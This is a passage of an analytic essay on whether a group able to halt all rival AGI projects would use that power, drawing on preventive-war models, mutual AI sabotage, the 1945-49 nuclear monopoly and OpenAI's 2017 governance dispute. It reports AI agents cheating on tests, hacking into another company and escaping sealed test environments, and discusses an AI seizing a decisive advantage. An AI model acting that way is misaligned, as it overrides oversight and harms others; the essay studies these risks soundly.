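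The critic makes a very strong claim, that acting alone is at least 100 times likelier to work than an agreement between governments. If a team acting alone had a 50% chance of success, the chance of an effective agreement could be no more than 0.5%. If the team's chance were 5%, the agreement's would have to be 0.05% or less. The critic gives no figures, and a reader who thinks governments have even a 5% chance of reaching an effective agreement can't accept the claim. The weaker view that acting alone is several times likelier to work is easier to defend, but the harm from fear and racing could then outweigh that advantage.

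A plan to halt rivals can also encourage racing by making it safer. One forum writer sketched this as a game between two equally able projects. With invented numbers, suppose each attempt at AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which both projects lose 1. The first to build a safe AGI gains 1 and the other gains nothing. If both race, the world faces the risk once if the winner halts the loser, and twice if it doesn't.

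| One project's expected payoff | Winner halts the loser | Winner leaves the loser alone |
|---|---|---|
| It races and so does its rival | −0.10 | −0.46 |
| It stays out while its rival races | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| It races while its rival stays out | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both stay out | 0 | 0 |

If the winner leaves the loser alone, a project does better to stay out when its rival races. But if the winner halts the loser, each project does better to race whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with negative payoffs. If the risk of catastrophe is lowered to 20%, both projects race under either rule, and halting the loser makes the race less dangerous. So the plan to halt the loser does most harm when AGI is dangerous enough that rivals might otherwise have stayed out.

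*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that when one state races, it persuades the other that it has to race too. In its illustrative payoffs, a state that races gets 3 if its opponent holds back and 1 if its opponent races. A state that holds back gets 3 if its opponent also holds back and 0 if its opponent races. The essay concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the opponent holds back and better if the opponent races. Anything that makes a state suspect its opponent might race, such as a laboratory's known plan to shut the others down, is therefore enough to make racing the better choice.

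### When a rival would rather fight now

Fear could also lead a rival to attack preventively, striking now because it expects its opponent to be much stronger later. Fearon treats preventive attack as a commitment problem. The rising state is willing to promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong it will gain by breaking the promise, and no higher authority can enforce it.

His model has two states dividing something worth 1 a year. A discount factor, d, measures how much they value next year compared with this year. If d is 0.9, having everything forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. The winner of a war keeps everything permanently. Let p be the rival's chance of winning a war now, q its chance later, and c its losses from fighting.

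Attacking now is worth p/(1 − d) − c to the rival. If it waits, the holder will offer only enough to make war not worth the trouble, which is q/(1 − d) − c, or nothing if that is negative. The best the holder can do in the meantime is to give up the whole of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. So the rival attacks if

p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, q/(1 − d) − c)

With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and c = 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 0.1 + 9q, so the rival attacks if q is below about 0.43. A fall in its chance of winning from 50% to just under 43% is therefore enough to make it attack, even though both sides would prefer a lasting settlement to a war.

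In Fearon's account, a rival attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This can happen without either side misunderstanding the other's motives. A rival could be quite sure that the holder of an AGI was decent and still expect to get worse terms on trade, territory and everything else.

The cost of war has little effect in this version because a weak rival's later terms depend on how much it wants to avoid war, which lets the holder collect the savings from peace. If c is 3, the threshold for q falls only from 0.43 to 0.41. The rival stops wanting to attack only when c reaches 4, because war is then worth no more than the single year's benefit that the holder can offer.

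In Powell's version of the model, the declining side makes the offers and keeps those savings. The table shows how low the rival's future chance of winning must be before it attacks, if its current chance is 50% and d is 0.9. Both columns use Powell's assumption that war destroys a fixed share of the benefits.

| Share of the benefits that war destroys | Holder sets the terms | Rival sets the terms |
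|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 43% | below 32% |
| 20% | below 42% | below 17% |
| 30% | below 40% | never attacks |
| 40% | below 37% | never attacks |

A group that could halt every rival would probably set the terms on AGI, but perhaps not on trade or borders, where other countries would still have plenty to bargain with. The more its power extended to those other matters, the more reason other countries would have to attack it early.

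Both versions assume that the two sides know and agree on p and q, that they care only about average results, that strength shifts once and permanently on a known date, and that war permanently eliminates the loser. Real rivals would know much less, and bombing a data centre wouldn't give the attacker permanent possession of anything. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* nevertheless argues that Fearon's causes, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

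### Slow and sudden advantages

Powell shows that several kinds of bargaining failure share one cause, a shift in power from one period to the next that is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift can therefore matter more than its eventual size.

With Fearon's numbers, if the rival's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% in one year, the rival attacks. If the chance falls by 3 points a year for ten years, the rival never attacks, because in every year it does better to accept the terms on offer and wait. Either decline would leave it with about a tenth of the yearly benefit if it did not attack. The largest first-year fall it would accept without attacking is about 6.7 points.

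*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, applies similar reasoning to AI. In its scenario, one of two nations leads and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker nation loses by attacking and wouldn't suffer unacceptable harm by waiting. If abilities jump abruptly and quickly give a decisive advantage, the weaker nation has a much stronger reason to attack. The paper also describes "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as hacking.

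War is less likely in the gradual scenario, but the leading nation could still gain control. The weaker nation is permanently behind, and Sytsma's simulations suggest that a compounding lead could leave it nearly powerless in the end. A slow rise would then give the leader control that it might have had to fight a war to get after a sudden rise. Gradual progress is safer in the long run only if the weaker side can use the extra time to catch up or protect itself.

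*Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to expect a decisive advantage to develop gradually. Perhaps no single step in ability is enough, and a state would need to be many steps ahead, so there may be no obvious moment for a rival to attack. But the essay accepts that AI systems that speed up their own development could quickly open a large lead.

Rivals may not be able to tell whether a state has such a capability. Pruet and colleagues note that a small data centre could produce important discoveries that an adversary would find almost impossible to see from outside, and that poor information can make a state complacent or frighten it into striking first. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the site Political Violence at a Glance, summarises work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, who argue that such uncertainty, not the commitment problem by itself, explains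 preventive wars. If others could see a weapon being built, a state that expected to be attacked for building one could choose not to. When they can't see, they may attack a state whether or not it is building one. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration believed Iraq had a nuclear programme, but it did not.

A laboratory could likewise provoke an attack without being anywhere near a rival-halting capability. Boasting about a coming superintelligence might be enough.

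### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace through the threat of early attack. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, for example by covertly corrupting its training runs, hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. Because every state expects this response, none makes the bid.

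*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the AI superpowers already deter one another from seeking dominance, because each could sabotage a rival's AI project relatively easily. It gives two reasons for rivals to intervene. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and a state that keeps control of a sufficiently capable one can threaten the survival of the others. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper recommends agreed steps of escalation, openness about what happens in data centres, and building those centres far from cities.

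Sabotage is more attractive than war in the model above. Suppose the rival gets half of the yearly benefit now and would get a tenth after the holder's rise, so that each year of delay is worth 0.4 to it. An operation with an even chance of causing a two-year delay is then worth about 0.4, before discounting. The rival comes out ahead if it loses less than that by carrying out the operation, whereas the war in the example brought a loss of 1 and an even chance of losing everything. But the rival would have to keep repeating the sabotage, and the target would learn from each attempt.

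Nuclear deterrence is easier to operate than MAIM. A nuclear state retaliates after an obvious attack, but under MAIM a state has to decide when an unfinished project inside a rival's buildings has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing a cyberattack on a data centre as a well-defined technical task, but they class setting escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects as "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundaries. They also recommend that the leading state make its projects easier to watch and bombing them less harmful, but a state that expected to win would have good reason to hide and harden them.

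*Against racing to AGI* supports part of the case, arguing that nobody can currently stop a well-resourced state from sabotaging or striking a data centre, and that such an attack would probably halt work there almost at once. It also reports that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the best-resourced states. Rivals could therefore steal a leading model as well as sabotage it. But the essay does not call any of this conclusive, because AI may strengthen defences and nobody knows what means states would be willing to use. A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centre is hard to believe if the bombing might start a nuclear war.

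Deterrence by sabotage would work best early, while projects are easy to attack and few people think they are worth a war. By the time everyone agreed that a project was dangerous, its AI might be helping to defend it.

### Whether such a capability is ever held

A project that its rivals can still wreck doesn't yet have the capability to halt them, since wrecking it would end the halt. It has only the prospect of that capability, which gives others reason to attack it while they can. Once the capability is finished and they can't destroy it, they have reason to give way instead.

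A group's project has to survive until the group gains the capability. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that a rival notices the project and stops it. The project then has an 86% chance of surviving three months, 54% of surviving a year and 16% of surviving three years. A group that announced its plan and took years to carry it out would probably never gain the capability unless it had very strong defences.

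The groups that do get through will therefore tend to be fast, secret or protected by a powerful state. Others won't defer to a secret group while they don't know what it can do. A state that protects a group can take over its capability or forbid its use. If a laboratory finishes quickly and its capability is public, others may well defer to it on AGI, but it still has to survive its own government's reaction.

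If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that sabotage is easy, the United States and China may each already be able to stop the other's AGI projects for a while, and anyone else's more easily still. Neither could then finish an AGI unless the other allowed it. In Coleman's terms, each would have much power to prevent an AGI and little power to initiate one, like two permanent members of the Security Council. Neither would control the world, or even the future of AI. To have more than a veto, one of them would also need to be safe from the other's sabotage.

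## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows

For about four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In between, the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor stopped its bomb programme. People often cite this period as evidence that a country can hold a decisive advantage without using it, but it is evidence of this only if the American advantage was decisive.

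### Bombs, bombers and war plans

For most of the period the United States had very few bombs. The official counts come from the Department of Energy (1993), and the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* gives estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

| Year | Official count | NRDC estimate, end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
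| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two columns probably disagree because they give counts from different times of year. They fit together well if the official counts come from about the middle of each year. The official figure for 1950 is 299, and the United States had nearly 300 bombs in June of that year.

The government kept these numbers secret and released the counts for 1946 onwards only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Most foreign governments that worried about the American arsenal in 1946 would not have known that it held about ten bombs.

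The American atomic bombs were hard to use. In April 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. In mid-1948 only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry one, all in a single unit in New Mexico, and a team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble each bomb. By June 1950 more than 260 aircraft could deliver one to a Soviet target, but the monopoly had ended ten months earlier.

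*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) follows the American war plans of these years. Under the first, Pincher, drafted in 1946, American bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to attack Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for a ground invasion. The planners hoped that atomic bombing might make the invasion unnecessary, but they didn't count on it. Later plans kept the emphasis on industry. While drafting Crankshaft, the 1948 plan, the planners considered killing civilians on a massive scale to break the Soviet people's will, but drew back because they didn't know whether that would work.

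In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people. It concluded that the bombing would not much weaken the Soviet will to fight and might strengthen it. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could probably overrun much of Western Europe. The emergency war plan that followed assumed that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

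The United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948, too few to hit all seventy cities even once. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination, and the American lead fell well short of that for most of the four years. The planners may have been too pessimistic about what the bombs could do, since no country has ever lost seventy cities in a few weeks. Each of the armed services also had a reason to play down a weapon that threatened its budget, though Gentile thinks they sincerely believed that a war between industrial powers would require all the services.

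The American lead may have been closest to decisive after the monopoly ended. By 1952 the official count of American bombs was 841, while Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights. Pimpale, citing the historian Marc Trachtenberg, treats the late 1940s to the mid-1950s as a single period in which only the Americans had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. This slightly overstates the American advantage, because the Soviet Union could have bombed American allies in Europe for some of that time. Still, 1952 is a better candidate than 1946 for an unused decisive advantage.

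### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants everywhere, license harmless plants and send inspectors into every country. Any state that broke the rules would be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

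A few days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which every country would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss how to enforce the ban. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it was useless without Soviet agreement.

The veto was one obstacle to Baruch's plan because, according to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stalin saw how easily the other members could outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. In Coleman's terms, a permanent member's power to prevent is 1, and Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up that power on a matter that could decide its survival.

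The order of the steps was at least as serious a problem. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed with nothing to stop a secret programme elsewhere. One already existed, since two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb. Each side was asking the other to trust a promise that would become tempting to break, and better wording probably would not have helped.

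### Proposals for preventive war

In the preventive-attack model from the previous section, the United States expected to lose ground, so it had a reason to strike early. Ralph Ofstie, an admiral who helped evaluate the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, recommended a largely nuclear preventive war in a classified memo. Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, taught that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy you, so attacking first is a form of defence. Outside the military, *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who reasoned that Stalin's Soviet Union, like Hitler's Germany, deserved a preventive war.

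The idea of striking first reached the president through official channels. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini tests, which included Ofstie as an adviser, recommended that the country revise its definition of aggression and prepare to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked those paragraphs for Truman's attention and called the matter a political decision. According to Gentile, they did not argue against the recommendation. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, explained in a covering letter that the proposal would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

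Truman didn't adopt the policy. In his memoirs he wrote that it was foolish to think war could stop war. When Anderson recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the air force removed him from his post. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the remark.

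The best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet Union had the bomb. During the monopoly, advocates mostly made their case in lectures, professional journals and secret memos, so the government never had to defend its restraint in a large public debate.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* says the most important reason for American restraint was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin was much less adventurous than Hitler. Both explanations are plausible. The same government had burned Tokyo and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in 1945, so the aversion can't have been simply to killing civilians, but those attacks came in a war that Japan had started.

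The practical reasons for restraint are hard to separate from the moral ones. A president who learned that bombing seventy cities would probably not win the war had little need to ask whether it was right. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953 with a far larger arsenal, is better evidence of restraint because he could have done much more. Pimpale quotes his explanation of why a nuclear war was unthinkable, which is both moral and practical: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

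### Eastern Europe and Berlin

A country can benefit from a weapon without using it. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman believed the monopoly would bring a great geopolitical advantage, but he did not foresee how vehemently Stalin would react, because Stalin took the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union.

The monopoly gave the United States no obvious advantage in Eastern Europe. Between 1945 and 1948 communist governments loyal to Moscow took power in Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and in February 1948 in Czechoslovakia. The Americans objected, but the Soviet army was already in most of these countries or nearby. The Americans did not threaten to bomb Moscow over the Polish elections, and such a threat would have been hard to believe.

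The Berlin blockade is a more ambiguous case. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Americans and British supplied it by air for almost a year. In July the United States also sent B-29 bombers to Britain. They looked like the planes that had bombed Japan, though none had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

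American officials concluded that this mixture of resolve and restraint had worked. But the bombers did not end the blockade in the summer of 1948, and the airlift removed most of the reason for continuing it. The bomb may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes, but even that is uncertain. American analysts at the time expected the Soviet Union to avoid a major war for several years, and it may have been just as unwilling to fight an America without atomic weapons.

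If the bomb did protect the airlift, the United States had some power to prevent action but very little to initiate it, the difference Coleman measured. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, the Soviet satellite governments and the blockade led Truman to rely more on atomic deterrence and led to the founding of NATO in April 1949.

### Whether nuclear threats get results

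Four years is a short record, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many more cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) concluded in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear weapons are uniquely poor at helping a state change another's behaviour. They present the evidence at greater length in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

Their data cover 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a change to the status quo and threatened force if it didn't get one. Some states made their threats jointly, which gives 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat counts as successful if the target gave in to every demand and the challenger did not use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over their target, the position the Americans held in the late 1940s, succeeded 16% of the time,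 compared with 33% for all others.

Those raw figures could mislead if nuclear states make threats in harder cases, so the two authors used a statistical model to allow for conventional strength, past conflicts, the stakes and any show of force. The model predicts that threats succeed 29% of the time when a nuclear state makes them and 41% when a non-nuclear state does, but the difference is not statistically significant. Nuclear states also made demands about territory or leadership, which the authors treat as the highest stakes, less often than other states did (51% against 72%).

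An objection on the political science blog Duck of Minerva survives these checks. Suppose strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are identical, but strong states gain 45% on average and weak states 15%, so a success rate can hide a large advantage. Knowing whether a dispute concerned territory doesn't show how much territory the challenger demanded.

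In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley points out that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias the comparison. In a study published in the same journal issue as the 2013 article, Matthew Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises, a result he defended on Duck of Minerva as strong and unambiguous. He reports that it holds in a sample of all states as well as among nuclear-armed ones. Beardsley and Victor Asal found that a nuclear monopoly helps. Both studies used the same database of international crises, though, and *Standoffs* reports that about 85% of the database's entries contain no coercive threat.

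Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both camps have counted the wrong cases. They find that only six of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in the data that Sechser and Fuhrmann used involved a nuclear threat, open or implied. Their own list contains ten nuclear threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded. They argue that a target that sees the danger coming and stays in the dispute is usually too committed for a bigger arsenal to decide the outcome. The balance of weapons matters more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan in 1945.

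Neither list contains much about 1945 to 1949. *Standoffs* lists no American threat before 1961. Its data leave out threats between states already at war, so Japan is absent. Downes and Glaser include Japan but class American conduct over Berlin as deterrence, since the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from taking further action. During the monopoly, then, the United States apparently made one successful demand backed by the bomb, on a country it was already fighting and had just bombed.

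Downes and Glaser consider whether the United States had no need to make threats because other states gave way in advance, and they doubt it. Nobody would expect a nuclear threat over a small matter, and a concession large enough to be worth one would be easy to see, but Downes and Glaser know of none. A target also does better to wait, since the threat may never come and the target can still give in if it does. This reasoning fits the late 1940s well, when the Soviet Union made no obvious concessions to the American monopoly and went on building its own bomb.

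### Comparing the bomb with a rival-halting capability

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the monopoly as a loose analogy for the position of the first project with a superintelligence. He writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. In theory, it could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible, then threatened a first strike, and if necessary carried it out, against the nuclear industry of any country that tried to follow. It could also have taken a gentler route and used the arsenal as a bargaining chip to create a world government with its own nuclear monopoly and no vetoes. He notes that Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured the threat of force at the time, while Baruch proposed a version of the gentler route. Bostrom asks whether the first project with a superintelligence would hold back as the Americans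 did, and he answers with a general list of reasons for restraint.

Bostrom's first route is close to a pivotal act with bombs, but the Americans lacked the means to complete one. Owning atomic weapons did not stop Soviet physicists from working. To stop them, the United States would have had to find their laboratories and reactors in a closed country, destroy them and then prevent anyone from rebuilding them. The first Soviet test came earlier than most American predictions, so the Americans probably knew too little about the programme to target it. An atomic war might have delayed the Soviet bomb by years, but the United States could not have reached the whole programme or kept it stopped. The monopoly is therefore not an example of a country having the capability to halt its rivals and leaving it unused.

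The American monopoly was temporary, and a president in 1947 could decline to attack knowing that the option would disappear in a few years whatever he did. A group able to halt its rivals would face the same choice every year if it could keep its lead. But if it holds back, its rivals can continue their work and may find a defence or build an equivalent, much as the Soviet Union did. An unused capability might therefore last no longer than the American monopoly, unless the group kept improving it.

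By the Harmon Report's estimate, using the bomb meant killing millions of people. Shutting down computers might kill nobody, unless hospitals or power grids relied on the same chips. *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives aversion to striking first as the main American reason for restraint, and a group that halted its rivals by corrupting their software would still have to strike first. But it would not have to kill millions of people, so Truman's restraint is only weak evidence about what such a group would do.

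Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the poor record of nuclear threats partly by the weapons' limits. A bomb can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it intact, and destroying it would provoke so much international backlash that few targets believe the threat. Neither reason applies to a laboratory that orders a rival to stop building an AGI and can stop it anyway with little harm to itself. So the record of nuclear coercion probably understates how readily AGI projects would give way. It is a better guide to what would happen if the laboratory demanded a province, at least while economies did not depend on AGI. The power to close other laboratories would be about as useful for that as atomic bombs were for getting the Soviet army out of Poland.

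## Whether the holder can credibly leave the capability unused

Truman never used the bomb against the Soviet Union, but in 1946 Stalin had no way of knowing that he wouldn't. A group able to halt every rival AGI project would leave other people in much the same position, and they could misjudge whether it would hold back. If they don't believe a group that does intend to hold back, they may attack it preventively. They could also trust a treacherous group, which could then wait safely and choose when to act.

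### Reasons to hold back

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive strategic advantage to form a singleton. One is that most people value extra resources less the more they already have. Few would stake all their savings on a coin toss that might double them. Someone whose satisfaction grew with the square root of her savings would refuse the bet unless winning quadrupled them. A rich laboratory or a comfortable country has a similar reason not to gamble what it has on ruling the world.

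Bostrom adds that people often don't maximise anything. They settle for good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or behave as they think a president or a research director should. They are also unsure what would follow from drastic action. Successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which discourages people from attempting something drastic, unprecedented and irreversible.

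Conspirators also have to fear one another. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred could seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to uphold the existing rules. Bostrom lists the cost of a takeover last, which would have been appalling in a nuclear war.

Bostrom thinks an AI that held the advantage would probably be less restrained than humans would be. It may not value additional resources less as it gains more, and it may have no social role to live up to. A superintelligence might also better predict the consequences of a takeover, and a single system would have no co-conspirators who could threaten its plans.

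These claims describe what an AI could be like, and they best fit a system that pursues one goal as far as it can. Today's models may pick up some human scruples, because they learn from human writing and their makers train them to follow rules. But they don't always follow those rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, and that Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems. Cheating on a test is much less serious than seizing power, but these incidents make it hard to rely on an AI's scruples when the stakes are higher.

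Bostrom's reasons for leaving such a capability unused concern world domination, and fewer of them apply to halting AGI projects. Halting the projects could kill far fewer people. If an AGI carries out most of the attack, only two people may be needed, and they have less to fear from a split among themselves than a hundred would. Risk aversion could even favor attacking, because a team that expects a rival's AGI to kill everyone is already risking everything by waiting.

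### Reasons to act

One commenter under *Pivotal Act Intentions* agrees that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but argues that a team that finds itself with the option should perhaps take it. In the commenter's view, having the option is evidence that powerful AI has arrived and that other teams are probably close behind, and regulation too weak to stop this team probably won't stop the next one. The commenter would like a norm that good people who stumble on such a system use it. The commenter thinks this norm wouldn't speed up a race, because people who merely want power would act anyway and good teams would be content to see another good team get there first.

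Another reader replies that a team reasoning well would have drawn these conclusions long before it finished its system. The reader adds that halting every rival might take only a month of hunting for bugs in widely used software, so the ability to do it would be weak evidence that AI was advancing very fast. If so, the team has less reason to hurry.

The first commenter does worry that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI, and treats this as a matter of comparing risks. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster from the team's own AI if it acts today, and further work halves that chance every six months. Each month of waiting also brings a chance, h, that a rival's AGI causes the disaster first. If the team waits t months and then acts, the total chance of disaster is

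1 − (1 − h)^t × (1 − 0.2 × 2^(−t/6))

| Months of waiting | Rivals' risk 1% a month | Rivals' risk 4% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 15% | 30% |
| 12 | 16% | 42% |
| 24 | 22% | 63% |

If the risk from rivals is 1% a month, the team does best to wait between six months and a year, and at 4% it does best to act at once. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the act ends the danger from rivals and that the team's AI does no harm until then. But as long as the rivals' risk doesn't fall, never acting is worse than acting at some point, so a well-meaning team that accepts this reasoning may delay but won't leave the capability unused.

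The commenter also asks whether teams would be systematically biased in making the comparison. One reason to expect this is that if several teams get the option one after another, the act happens as soon as one of them is confident enough. If five careful teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one makes the mistake.

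Pimpale gives a more selfish reason to act. An actor that is willing to use a decisive advantage and nearly certain of success has a strong incentive to take the first one that would work, because competitors may catch up and a later opportunity may not be as good. The prospect of losing the option forces a reluctant actor to make a decision it might otherwise have put off.

A norm of using the capability for good would also make the holder's good reputation less reassuring. If decent people are supposed to stop dangerous projects when they can, evidence that the holder is decent is evidence that it will stop them. A conscientious holder could end a foreign laboratory's work as easily as an ambitious one could, even if that laboratory's own government considered the laboratory safe.

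### The email of September 2017

In 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit less than two years old, its founders negotiated over turning it into a company. Elon Musk, its co-chair and one of its funders, wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. On 20 September, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman that they had been wrong to nearly agree. OpenAI (2024) published the email while fighting a lawsuit by Musk, so it had an interest in which messages people saw, but the email is also among the exhibits in the case.

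Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he didn't want to control the final AGI. They answered that the proposed terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they feared that he would keep that control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". They therefore thought it was a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...", especially when another structure could avoid that possibility.

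They did mention Musk's motives: he had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job, and they took this as a sign of how much control mattered to him. But their conclusion doesn't need that evidence. If the most modest person in the world had been in Musk's place, the path to absolute control would still have existed, and she could have changed her mind or handed her position to somebody worse. Pettit's case against the kind master works the same way.

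In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment because they didn't understand his "cost function", and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Altman could in principle have settled this worry about his motives with a good explanation, but no explanation from Musk could have settled the worry about his control. Musk would have had the same control even if he were completely sincere about his intentions.

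Musk suggested that his OpenAI colleagues' greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. In 2023 the threat to leave did work against OpenAI's board, but most of the staff made it together, and the company still needed them.

A week before the email, Musk had proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He would have clear control at first, but "this will change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members, when his four seats would give him 25% influence.

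However, his sketch also required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new member. With four of the first seven seats, Musk's side could have won every ordinary vote and blocked every new director, so he would have lost control only if he agreed to. The emails don't show that anyone pointed this out, and Musk was offering rough terms late at night, but the rule fits his colleagues' description of a path to absolute control.

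Even on a board of sixteen, 25% understates Musk's influence. Suppose nine votes carry a motion, his four directors always vote together, and the other twelve vote independently and at random. His group then has a power to prevent of 83% and a power to initiate of 65% by Coleman's measures. Real directors would probably form groups of their own, which could lower both figures.

Nine minutes after the email of 20 September, Musk replied that he had had enough and that discussions were over. He accused them of treating his money as free funding for a start-up. He left the board the following February.

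Sutskever and Brockman didn't describe the other structure they had in mind, and finding one is harder than they implied in their email. In Altman's first sketch of OpenAI, from June 2015, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding any unclear cases. No one person could have become a dictator under that plan, but three of the five might have been able to take that power together.

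### Five ways to give the capability up

If the holder's intentions don't reassure anyone, it has to change what it is able to do, or at least let others monitor it. It has five main options.

| What the holder does | Can outsiders see it? | Can the holder reverse it? | What happens to the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the capability | They can see the deletion, but not whether a copy exists | Yes, from a copy or by rebuilding | Disappears if no copy survives |
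| Splits control | They can see the agreement, but not whether one party made a copy | Only with enough of the other parties | Moves to any group large enough to act |
| Hands it to a government | Mostly | Hardly, unless it kept a copy | Moves |
| Gives rivals the means to resist | Rivals can test the defence themselves | Not for that method of attack | Shrinks as far as the defence works |
| Admits inspectors | They see what the inspectors may report | Yes, by ending their access | Stays where it is |

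Destroying the capability would be harder to verify for an AI model than for a nuclear weapon. South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs around 1990, and international inspectors could check its story by working out how much enriched uranium the country had made and where it had gone. A trained AI model is a file, and copying it uses up no material that inspectors could track. If the model has been on 20 computers and each has a 1% chance of still holding a forgotten copy, there is an 18% chance that at least one copy survives, and even an honest holder wouldn't know.

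Deleting the system doesn't remove what the staff learned. A team that has built it once could probably do so again faster if it still had the chips. Scrapping the chips would be more convincing, since outsiders can see an empty data centre, but it would also end the holder's other work. A team that wanted the capability because it feared a rival's AGI would give up its protection while its rivals carried on.

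Several parties can each hold part of a key that unlocks the model, so that it runs only when enough of them agree. Suppose each of five keyholders independently has a 20% chance of agreeing to an improper use and a 90% chance of agreeing to a use in a real emergency.

| Keyholders needed | Improper use goes ahead | Emergency use goes ahead |
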